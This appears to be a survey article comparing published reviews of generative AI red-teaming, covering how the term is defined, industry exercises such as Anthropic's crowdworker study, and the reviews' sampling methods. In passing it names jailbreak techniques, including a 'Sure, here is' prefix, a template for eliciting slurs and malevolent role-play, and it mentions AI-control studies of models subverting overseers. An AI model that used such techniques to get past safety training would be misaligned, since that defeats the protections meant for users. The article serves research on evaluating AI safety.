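# Reviews of Published Generative AI Red-Teaming Exercises and Their Inconsistencies

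## What red teaming is and why its meaning is disputed

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Since 2022, the companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) have used the term for a large part of their safety testing. According to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, every major model developer now claims to do some form of red teaming. Governments have written the term into policy, and researchers have published many papers under it, but there is much less agreement about what counts as red teaming.

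### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the American military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates its formal use to the 1960s, when planners modeled the Soviet Union's behavior by having a "red team" play the Soviet side against a "blue team" representing the United States. The practice of appointing someone to take the opponent's side is centuries older. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives the example of the Devil's Advocate, the Catholic official whose job was to argue against candidates for sainthood.

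Computer security specialists later borrowed the term. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organization, so that the organization can see what a successful attack would do and which of its defenses work. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call this imitation the defining feature of red teaming.

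Red teaming differs from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for ways into a computer system. A red team starts from a particular opponent and works out what that opponent would want and how they would try to get it, which may include talking their way past the front desk. Defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming but often have no warning of a red team.

Some technology companies had AI red teams several years before chatbots became popular, but the practice spread with generative AI. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text). *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published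 by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes tasks such as getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a fake credit card number that the organizers had planted.

Contestants typed sentences into a chat window and did not have to break into a computer. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to what a security red team does. The faults were also of a different kind, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's dubious answer is bad enough to count. By comparison, when someone is hired to test a building by breaking in, everyone can agree on whether they got in.

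### What happens in an exercise

An exercise is one red-teaming activity with its own goal, testers, target (the model under attack) and time period. The organizers tell the testers what the target is not supposed to do, and the testers try to make it do that. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A tester asks for fake news, and the target answers with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false.

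Then a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, but in large exercises it is usually software: a list of phrases that signal a refusal, a classifier (a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe), or another language model with written scoring instructions. The pizza headline counts as a successful attack under a list of refusal phrases, because the answer contains none of them. A human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone and score it as a failure. Classifiers and language models can score it either way, depending on whether they treat misinformation as a harm.

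The tester rewords the request and tries again, perhaps a few dozen times, or thousands if a program writes the prompts. Someone then tallies the scores and writes a report, and the developer may add safeguards against the attacks that worked, such as a filter that blocks similar output.

The usual summary figure in such a report is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attempts that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attempts

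If testers make 200 attempts and the judge counts 10 as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. Both numbers depend on choices. A different judge might count more or fewer successes, and the total depends on what the organizers call an attempt. If a tester gets a forbidden answer on the fifth wording of a request, the ASR is 20% when each prompt counts as an attempt and 100% when each goal does.

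Most testers try to get past guardrails, a general term for safety training, filters and other measures meant to stop harmful output. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreaks are often ordinary sentences, so people with no technical background can find them.

Some exercises deliberately test a model without its guardrails, so they measure what the model can do rather than how well the guardrails hold. CSET (2025) suggests that an exercise meant to test guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. It also found that people use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", the practice of testing a system to learn what it can do.

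Testers also need some idea of whom they are imitating. A threat model describes what harm is feared, who would cause it and what that person can do. For a single chatbot, the threat could be a teenager with a free account who wants it to produce insults, a fraudster who wants a thousand fake product reviews, or a thief who wants to copy the model itself. A developer would learn almost nothing about the thief from an exercise that imitates the teenager. The threat model also determines what resources testers should have, since an hour in a chat window doesn't show what an attacker could do with months and a lot of computing power. Feffer and colleagues want organizers to answer, among other questions, whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's.

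In model-level testing, testers attack the model alone, while in system-level testing they attack it together with its filters, interface, tools and data. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) describes how Microsoft did both with Bing Chat, its search chatbot. Microsoft learned in October 2022 of GPT-4, the OpenAI model it would later use in Bing Chat. More than 20 specialists in fields including law and security first attacked the raw model, without Microsoft's own protections, to find as many kinds of failure as they could.

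As the product matured, more than 50 specialists attacked the application with its protections in place, in weekly rounds that each covered certain features and risks. They found new risks even though they already had a list from the raw model. Microsoft concluded that it needed to test both the model and the applications, because many risks depend on the context in which people use the model.

The argument for testing whole systems is older than AI. Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can add up to a vulnerable system, and that a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its components are not. Testing a model alone therefore does not settle whether the product is safe. Most exercises still look at single models in isolation, according to CSET. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) regard this as a retreat from the original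 purpose of red teaming, which they describe as an exercise in critical thinking. They want red teams to examine a system's whole life cycle, including the people who use it and the environment it runs in.

### Attempts at a definition

The US government made the best-known attempt to define the term. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to test an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the system's developers. Under this definition, dedicated teams "most often" do the work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen or unwanted behavior, limitations, or risks from misuse.

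Under the NIST glossary, a red team must imitate an attacker. The order's phrase "most often" made this typical but optional, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out. Read literally, the order's definition would have covered a methodical check of a hiring tool for bias, even if nobody involved had an adversary in mind.

Feffer and colleagues listed what someone trying to follow the definition would still have to guess:

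- **Faults:** which undesirable behaviors and risks red teaming can or should catch.
- **Testers:** who takes part besides the developers.
- **Resources:** what the testers have to work with, and how to organize the work so that they find as much as possible.
- **Report:** how to document the risks that turn up, whom to tell, and who deals with them.

They also asked whether red teaming is enough to judge a system's safety and, if not, what else is needed. They put the complaint more bluntly by asking whether red teaming is "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". The order did also tell the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to develop guidelines for red-teaming tests, which was the natural place for such details. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in his *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

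In the same month as the order, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, wrote that there was "a lack of clarity on how to define" AI red teaming and on which approaches counted as red teaming. It proposed defining the term as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

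The rest of the document uses the term for a wide range of work. Besides the Bing Chat work, it describes 41 researchers and professionals testing early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI, a DeepMind project in which one language model wrote questions to provoke another, and biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours testing whether an Anthropic model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic concedes in its contribution that red teaming AI systems is "presently more art than science".

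The meaning of red teaming was still unsettled in December 2024, when CSET brought together people from universities, government and industry for a workshop on AI testing. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it had no best practices. Some red teamers and researchers, however, hold that the term now includes safety testing that does not imitate an adversary. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian, et al., 2026) defines red teaming as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms, which is about as close to a common definition as the literature gets. The paper still starts from the premise that red teaming generally lacks structure.

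The dispute matters because people draw comfort from the term. CSET observes that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, listeners often hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. An exercise can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot prove that a model is safe, because a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), from the New York research institute Data & Society, warns against treating red teaming as a seal of approval, because it assesses a system only on the tests that somebody ran. Readers therefore need to know which tests those were. Critics use the term "security theater" for measures that reassure people without making them safer.

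Reviewers who have compared the published exercises say that the term "red teaming" covers such different activities that saying a model was red-teamed tells a reader little. Feffer and colleagues, whose 2024 review covered six exercises and 104 research papers, argued more narrowly that red teaming "may be a valuable big-tent idea", but that gestures towards it, based on its public definitions, "as a panacea for every possible risk verge on security theater".

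## The reviews and what each one counted

At least nine reviews of red teaming, or of attacks on generative AI more broadly, came out between January 2024 and November 2026. The reviewers searched in different places, excluded different works and recorded different information about the rest, and the reliability of their findings depends on those choices.

### Catalogues of attacks and studies of practice

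Five of the nine reviews mainly catalogue ways to attack and defend a model. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) examines 129 papers and sorts the attacks by the model ability each one exploits. For instance, language models learn to continue whatever text comes before, so some attackers add an opening such as "Sure, here is" for the model to complete. Other attacks exploit a model's command of many languages. The survey, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, also covers defenses, scoring methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It is useful for choosing an attack, but it has no section on who the testers are or what organizers report.

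*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) covers automated red teaming, in which one model writes the attacks and another judges the target's answers. A 2026 survey by Zejian Chen and co-authors covers jailbreaks of language models and of models that also take images. Two other 2026 surveys, one by Zhihang Deng and co-authors and one by Mohamed Amine Ferrag and co-authors, cover agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools as well as answering questions.

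The other four examine how people do red teaming. One is a technical report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), whose lead author, Anusha Sinha, also led *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the report reviews the literature on AI red teaming and cyber red teaming in parallel. The remaining three are the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues, the 2026 review by a team that Feffer also led, and the 2026 review by Wan and colleagues.

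### How the reviewers chose their material

For their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues gathered three kinds of evidence. For industry exercises, they searched reports and news stories and chose six: Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two exercises by Anthropic on versions of its Claude model, and the public competition at DEF CON. They warn that companies disclose too little for any such selection to reflect the full range of practice. The information on these six also comes from very few documents, and the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 paper is a source for four of them.

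For research papers, they mainly searched arXiv (a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review), Google Scholar, the conference site OpenReview, and the digital libraries of two scholarly societies, ACL for computational linguistics and ACM for computing. Their keywords were "red-teaming", "ai red-teaming", "jailbreak" and "llm jailbreak". They added papers they already knew and others they found by following references (snowball sampling), for a total of 104.

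Feffer and colleagues included "jailbreak" because they thought the jailbreaking literature contains techniques similar in spirit to those of red teams. That is reasonable, but it brought in a lot of work with a different purpose. Some of the 104 papers propose defenses, such as detecting attacks by measuring how improbable a prompt's text is. Others predate the popularity of the term "red teaming". One is a 2020 set of prompts for measuring how often models produce toxic text, and another is a 2021 test for hate speech detection software, which is not generative. Neither was presented as red teaming. Feffer and colleagues nevertheless write that researchers and practitioners have tried many ways of evaluating generative AI and "have all described them as red-teaming", which their sample does not support.

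The third kind of evidence was public replies to NIST, which asked in December 2023 how it should carry out its tasks under President Biden's executive order, including those on red teaming. Feffer and colleagues used the replies to extend and check their analysis. Some were a few angry lines from anonymous people, many about companies training AI on artists' work without consent, while others were reports of several dozen pages.

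Individuals and civil society groups sent the most comments. The review's categories were rough, since its examples of government agencies include the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The commenters also selected themselves, and small companies often used their replies to advertise products. The comments are decent evidence that companies with red-teaming experience wanted clearer guidance, since several said so, but they can't show how common any opinion was.

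Wan and colleagues followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews under which reviewers state how many works they dropped at each step. In June 2025, they searched the ACL and ACM libraries and the proceedings of four large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) for papers that matched "red teaming" and at least one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" and "guideline". Because the ACL library's search page shows only the first 100 results, they also ran a keyword search over its full catalogue of 108,285 papers.

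This produced 433 papers. Two authors independently read every abstract and kept 99 papers that attacked text-based language models or agents. They split the 99 between them for a full reading and dropped 23 more, which left 76. They excluded three groups of papers:

- papers mainly about models that handle images as well as text, or that generate images
- papers about mathematical problem-solving or about the safety of generated code
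- papers about red teaming outside language models, such as password cracking or malware detection

The reviewers set no earliest date and accepted any attack technique. Their search terms probably favor papers that propose a framework over papers that only report an exercise. Unlike the 2024 review on jailbreaks, they searched only for work that uses the term "red teaming". They acknowledge that they may have missed industry reports, preprints and jailbreak studies that use other words.

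For the 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues started from the works in earlier reviews, including the 2024 one, the survey by Lin and colleagues and the Carnegie Mellon report. They then searched arXiv, Google Scholar and the ACL and ACM libraries for "red-teaming" and "automated red-teaming", and followed references until further searching turned up nothing new. They ended with 228 works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods.

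They studied the instructions that organizers give to testers, so they needed works that included them. They excluded red teaming in other fields, such as cybersecurity, and fixed jailbreak texts that a user pastes into a chat, such as the well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt. They also excluded attacks that work on a model's internals without using prompts or further training.

The last rule excludes some work that the 2024 review counted. For example, Haoran Wang and Kai Shu found a way to push a model toward toxic text by altering its internal activity while it runs. The published title of their paper describes this as red-teaming, and the 2024 review included it among its 104 papers, but the 2026 review names it as out of scope. Both decisions make sense for their purposes, but the two reviews' totals reflect different scopes.

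Even with these exclusions, the 190 automated works are a mixed group. They include studies of "AI control", in which researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers and test whether the safeguards would still work.

Srivastava and colleagues, who also followed PRISMA, ran the loosest search. They queried five databases for papers from 2022 to 2025, using nineteen search terms joined by "or". The terms included "automated", "algorithmic" and "profanity", so an open-access computing paper in English could qualify just by having "automated" in its abstract. The databases returned more than 1.3 million records, and a first filter cut these to 4,340.

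Many of those records had little to do with red teaming. The datasets that came up most often were CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet, which are collections of pictures for training and testing image-recognition software. The review acknowledges that these are not directly associated with red teaming, but it still charts the 4,340 records by year as publications on automated red teaming and treats the rise from 376 in 2022 to 1,352 in 2025 as a sign of growing interest. The chart is weak evidence for that because the search terms were broad and the filter kept exactly 1,000 records from each of two databases and 500 from a third, so the totals partly reflect those cutoffs.

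Srivastava and colleagues also left out arXiv, reasoning that its papers have not been peer reviewed and will later appear in journals in improved form. This is a serious limitation because so much of the field's work appears on arXiv first.

### What they recorded about each work

In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues asked five groups of questions: what the organizers meant by red teaming and by success, which model they tested and at what stage, what threat model they used, who the testers were and what resources they had, and what the results were. Two authors independently drew themes from notes on each case and paper. The team published the notes as an open spreadsheet, so anyone can check the classifications.

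They then labeled each of the 104 papers by kind of risk and kind of attack. They chose these two labels because research papers rarely discuss the makeup of the team or the cost of the work in much detail. As a result, most of the 2024 review's information on staffing, time and disclosure comes from the six exercises, not the papers.

Wan and colleagues coded narrower, more factual features of each of the 76 papers: the dataset of harmful requests, the list of risks, the definition of harm and its source, the judge, and the metrics. The two authors each coded half of the papers and then checked all the codes together, so they cannot report how often two people working separately would have chosen the same code.

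For the 2026 review, three of the authors read overlapping portions of the instructions, labeled what they saw and merged the labels into thirteen dimensions, such as the length of the instructions and whether they define harm. They discussed disagreements instead of measuring them, so this review has no agreement figure either. Two authors went back over the definitions of harm because the first round of labels had mixed them up with examples and scoring criteria.

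Feffer and colleagues also gave a spreadsheet of the works to ChatGPT's "deep research" tool and asked it to compare the types of instructions. Its answer inspired an early version of their table of dimensions. They later revised every row and checked each entry against the original sources, but they acknowledge that the tool may have influenced which dimensions they noticed.

Without agreement figures, a reader should trust the plain facts in these reviews more than the interpretive labels. Two people will usually agree on whether a paper defines harm, but they are less likely to agree on which kind of risk it studies. Feffer and colleagues themselves describe their two main risk types as the ends of a spectrum.

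The table compares the five reviews whose scope and selection are clearest.

| Review | Years covered | Sample | How the reviewers chose it | What they coded | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feffer and colleagues, 2024 | Exercises from 2022–2023, papers from 2020–2024 | 6 exercises, 104 papers, comments to NIST | News and reports for exercises; keywords, including "jailbreak", for papers | Goals, target, threat model, testers, outcome; for papers, risk type and attack type | Exercises that companies kept private |
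| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly 2023 onward | 129 papers | No methods section | Attack strategies, defenses, scoring, benchmarks | Testers, resources and reporting |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2026 | 2022–2025 | 4,340 records after a first filter | Nineteen broad terms in five databases; open access and English only | Automated methods, datasets, defenses, standards | arXiv papers, papers behind paywalls |
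| Wan and colleagues, 2026 | No start date, up to June 2025 | 76 papers out of 433 | "Red teaming" plus "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline" in six venues or libraries | Datasets, risk lists, definitions of harm, judges, metrics | Industry reports, preprints, jailbreak papers that use other terms |
| Feffer and colleagues, 2026 | 2021–2026 | 38 manual and 190 automated works | Earlier reviews, keywords and references, until saturation | Thirteen dimensions of instructions | Fixed jailbreak texts, attacks on model internals, unpublished instructions |

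### What such samples can show

These samples show range well. In the 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found exercises that lasted thirty minutes and others that lasted two weeks. Two published examples are enough to establish that spread, however the reviewers found them, and a larger sample could only widen it. For the most part, the criticism that red teaming varies widely needs this kind of evidence, although a reviewer who counts defense papers as red teaming will find more variety than one who doesn't.

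The samples are much worse at showing how common something is. Automated methods make up 83% of the works in the 2026 review, but that doesn't mean 83% of red teaming is automated. A new attack algorithm is a publishable research result, while a company's manual exercise may get a paragraph in a system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) or no mention at all. None of the reviewers drew a random sample, and nobody has a complete list of exercises to draw one from. Wan and colleagues say their counts describe their 76 papers, not the field as a whole.

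Published accounts also omit details. Some researchers withhold their instructions so that others can't misuse them, and some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. When testers meet in person, organizers may give explanations that don't appear in the final report. Testers may therefore have been given a definition of harm even if a review finds none in the document.

The samples also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some works several times. The 2024 review includes DeepMind's Gopher exercise and one of Anthropic's Claude exercises among its six industry cases, and the research papers describing them among its 104 papers. Those papers are also among the 228 works in the 2026 review.

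The reviews also share authors. Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, all co-wrote the 2024 review, the Carnegie Mellon report and the 2026 review. Agreement among these three publications amounts to one research group repeating its view with more material. The review by Wan and colleagues shares no authors with them and used its own search, so agreement between the two teams is stronger evidence.

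## Goals, testers and access in published exercises

All six industry exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024 revealed harmful behavior that the developers' more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The exercises differed in their goals, their testers, and how much time and access the testers had.

Only one of the six published all of its attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke its models into bad behavior. It also gives the testers' instructions and pay, and discusses what the exercise probably missed. The table's details of that study come from this report, and the rest come from the 2024 review and the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 paper. "Not stated" means the review doesn't give the detail, although the company may have published it elsewhere.

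| Exercise | Goal | Target | Testers | Time | Access | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, crowdworker study | Find, measure and reduce harmful output | Twelve research models | 324 US crowdworkers | About 30 minutes per set of five conversations; sets repeatable | Chat window | All 38,961 attacks |
| DeepMind, Gopher | Find offensive replies and leaked data | Gopher, a language model | Another language model | Not stated | Full access to the model | Some examples |
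| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Broad; early rounds set later priorities | Early versions of GPT-4 | 41 researchers and professionals | Six to seven months; hours not stated | Not stated for this exercise | Some examples |
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | As many kinds of failure as possible, then particular features | Raw GPT-4, then the application | More than 20 specialists, then more than 50 | Weekly rounds on the application; total not stated | First without Microsoft's protections, then with them | No examples |
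| Anthropic, national security | Risks to national security | Claude 2 | Chosen experts; number not stated | Six to seven months | Not stated for this exercise | No examples; findings judged too sensitive |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | Set challenges | Eight language models | Conference attendees | One session each, 50 minutes at most | Through an API (a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers) | No examples when the review appeared |

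### What the organizers were looking for

National security was the narrowest goal of the six. Feffer and colleagues found broad goals more common, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior in general. Developers know they cannot predict everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, so they hope a broad goal will lead testers to look for many kinds of problems. But some of Anthropic's crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

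Microsoft called its early work on Bing Chat red teaming, but the reviewers thought that some of it was closer to open-ended experimentation, meant to learn what the raw model could do.

Anthropic also used its crowdworker study to produce training data. After each message, the tester saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. Having two replies gave the tester two chances per message to get a harmful one. Anthropic used the labeled pairs to train a preference model, a program that gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

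Anthropic then used the preference model to build two kinds of safer chatbot. One used rejection sampling, writing sixteen replies to every message and showing only the two with the best scores. The other was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the chatbot itself so that its replies score well. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739 of 38,961) targeted a single model, because Anthropic needed that many comparisons to train its preference models.

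The reviewers class Anthropic's crowdworker study as a single round of testing, like DeepMind's exercise, the national-security exercise and DEF CON 31. The label fits poorly, since testers attacked one model, Anthropic used their choices to build new models, and testers then attacked those too. OpenAI and Microsoft worked in repeated rounds and used early results to decide which risks to examine next.

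Ganguli and colleagues compared these two kinds of safer chatbot with a plain model and with one given 14 example conversations to imitate, in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. All four kinds came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The testers did not know which of the twelve models they were testing.

The main result was that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model showed no clear trend. The RLHF trend appears only in the preference model's scores, which RLHF trains a chatbot to raise. The testers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but often because they avoided answering.

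Another result is better evidence for the value of red teaming. In Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, the 14 example conversations had made models noticeably less toxic, but they made almost no difference against live testers. The report suggests that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the testers.

### Crowds

Feffer and colleagues sort the testers in the six exercises into crowds, chosen experts and language models. The crowds were Anthropic's paid workers and the attendees at DEF CON 31. Both groups had only API access to the models and worked in sessions of about 30 to 50 minutes. Each DEF CON attendee got one session.

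The reviewers argue that such limits push people toward harms that are quick to produce, so anything harder to attack may go untested. The Anthropic data offers some support for this. Some workers found a template that asked for an insulting word starting with a given letter for a given group, then produced many attacks by changing the group and the letter.

Ganguli and colleagues attribute this behavior to pay, which is probably a more important reason than shortage of time. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers earned more per hour by finishing sets faster, so they had little reason to spend time on difficult ideas.

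Workers in Anthropic's exercise could take as many sets as they liked. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. At the report's rate of at least two sets an hour, that is up to 60 hours per person. The review notes that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Anthropic's busiest testers came fairly close, although most of them were presumably paid by the set. An organizer who wants more variety from a crowd might therefore do better to change the pay than to lengthen the sessions.

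The report acknowledges that the crowd missed some attacks. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although they had been trained partly on Python code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got an RLHF model to produce offensive text by telling it to play a malevolent character, and this kind of attack does not appear in the published data.

Some workers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine. The researchers did not know whether those workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The report suggests bringing in outside organizations with the relevant knowledge.

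Anthropic also told workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. That was a sensible protection, but it may have affected which topics they covered. In a sample of 1,000 attacks that other workers labeled by topic, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and violence, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common.

Crowdworkers are also unrepresentative of the public. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't test whether people with different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

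### Chosen experts

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic's national-security team chose testers for their expertise in fields such as law, healthcare and security. These teams had fewer limits on time and computing power than crowdsourced testers. Most used an API, as the crowds did, but some received versions of the model without guardrails. Feffer and colleagues found that experts set different priorities and explored them in more detail.

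Reports on two of the six exercises mention six to seven months of testing before release, and the reviewers contrast this with the half-hour tasks given to crowdworkers. The contrast is misleading because it compares the length of a whole project with the length of a single task. Data collection for Anthropic's crowdworker study ran from November 2021 to June 2022, about as long as the expert projects.

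Total hours would be a better comparison, but they are available for only part of the expert work. The Frontier Model Forum's figure of more than 150 hours for Anthropic's biosecurity experts averages about six hours a week, if it covers the same six-month project. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks in sets of five, at two or more sets an hour, which took up to 3,900 hours. Experts probably used their time better, since they could judge answers in their own field, but the published figures do not show that they spent more hours.

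Choosing experts brings its own bias, because the organizer's choice of fields largely decides which risks get attention. The reviewers also point to a conflict of interest, since a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold a model, although the crowdworker study attacked research models, not a product awaiting release.

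The review found that companies usually disclosed what they paid crowds but not what they spent on experts or automated testing, and that none of the six gave a complete figure. Anthropic came closest. In its paper, Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more and say that engineering and computing would raise the total at least tenfold. If that ratio is typical, crowd pay is a small part of the total cost, and outside groups would struggle to repeat such a study.

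### Language models as testers

In DeepMind's exercise, the attacking model wrote the questions and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The method found groups of people whom the target model discussed offensively, and got the model to reveal personal information and private training data.

Automated testers do not get bored or need protecting from upsetting text. They are limited by the number of prompts that the attacking model can generate and the computing power available for retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Feffer and colleagues say that such work usually requires full access to the model's parameters, which would restrict it to developers and people they trust. This fits DeepMind's exercise but is no longer typical. Their 2026 review describes automated testers that work through APIs against many kinds of AI system, and most of the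 methods it lists involve no fine-tuning.

Automated red-teaming can still find only the harms its classifier recognizes. These classifiers learn from existing datasets, such as Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which contains about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say offensive things. The workers' messages were limited to 30 words. If the workers never elicited a certain kind of harm, a classifier trained on their conversations may well miss it.

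The choice of team probably affects what an exercise finds, as the reviewers argue, but the six exercises can't show how much, because no two of them set different kinds of team on the same model with the same goal. The experts and the crowds looked for different things in different systems, in some cases years apart. Anthropic planned to compare manual and automated attacks directly, which would have been a better test.

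### The spread among 38 manual exercises

The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues covers many more manual exercises, in which people did the attacking. Its appendix sorts the 38 manual works into lists by features such as team size and duration. The lists give names but no totals, so the counts below are this report's own.

| Feature | Exercises listed, out of 38 | How they divide |
|---|---|---|
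| Goal | 26 | 21 specific categories of harm, 5 open-ended |
| Team size | 19 | 15 under 100 testers, 3 with 100–999, 1 with 1,000 or more |
| Expertise | 15 | 9 experts in a subject, 4 experienced red teamers (one exercise had both), 2 crowdworkers, 1 general public |
| Incentive | 14 | 12 money, 2 other rewards |
| Duration | 9 | 2 under an hour, 4 hours to days, 3 weeks |

Published exercises differ widely on every feature. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, paid testers $38 for a session of under an hour, in which they tried to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes that had been used against them. In a healthcare exercise, 12 groups of three to five people worked at the same time. The largest exercise was a public competition, co-organized by the UK AI Security Institute, in which at least 1,000 people tried to break AI agents for prize money. Some organizers offered no money,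 while others paid testers and also appealed to their wish to make AI safer.

The lists seem to contradict the 2024 review on goals. Broad goals were more common among the review's six industry exercises, while specific goals outnumber open-ended ones by about four to one among the lists' manual exercises with a listed goal. The samples differ too much for this to show a change in practice over two years. The review's sample is mostly companies testing their own general-purpose chatbots before or around release. The lists' manual exercises are mostly research papers, many about a single field such as medicine or finance, where a specific goal is natural. Only one of the six industry exercises, Anthropic's crowdworker study, also appears in the lists of manual works.

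The line between the two labels is also unclear. The appendix lists the healthcare exercise as open-ended but lists another exercise, in which experts tested ChatGPT on medicine, under specific harms. There may be a good reason, but the paper does not give one.

The gaps in the lists matter more. Only half of the 38 exercises appear under any team size, and about a quarter under any duration. The paper does not say whether the other organizers withheld these details or the reviewers did not list them. The reviewers left out at least one detail they had, since the paper describes Meta's exercise as crowdwork but its appendix does not list it under crowdworkers. Seven of the 38 exercises do not appear in any list. The lists therefore do not show that organizers withheld the duration of three-quarters of the exercises, or that most exercises used fewer than 100 people.

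A few entries in the appendix deserve caution. It lists HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in tricking language models, as having fewer than 100 testers. The title of the organizers' paper describes it as a global prompt hacking competition, so such a small number would be surprising. Without HackAPrompt, 14 of the 18 exercises with a listed size had fewer than 100 testers, so the overall picture barely changes. The entry for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public red-teaming events, cites an announcement of funding for a red-teaming app, which is weak evidence for how any exercise worked.

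Another entry arguably falls outside the review's scope. As the review describes it, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours of breaking into ordinary computer systems, in competition with an AI agent, so the AI was an attacker rather than a target. The instructions came from Gray Swan, an AI security company. This is one of the five exercises with an open-ended goal, so excluding it would leave four.

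## Targets, threat models and methods in the research papers

In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by risk type and attack type. They used the totals to argue that red teaming has no agreed definition and that researchers put too much effort into the wrong harms.

### Contested harms and agreed harms

The review calls a risk *dissentive* if people may disagree about how to define it or how dangerous it is. Hate speech is an example because it has many definitions. A risk is *consentive* if people agree on both the definition and the danger, so they can judge the content without knowing its context, and a properly working system should never produce it. The review's examples are leaked private information, leaked training data, insecure code, and material for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

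The review also divides the papers by approach:

- **Brute force:** People write the prompts and read the answers. They may be the researchers themselves, company staff, crowdworkers or contestants.
- **Brute force with AI:** AI models write the test prompts, look for errors in the answers, or both.
- **Algorithmic search:** A program starts from one prompt and keeps changing it, at random or with some guidance, until something goes wrong.
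- **Targeted attack:** The attacker aims at a particular part of the system, such as a step in its training, its API or its weak grasp of less common languages.

| Approach | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
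| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

The two papers under "neither" argue that testers may have to work out from scratch what counts as a problem.

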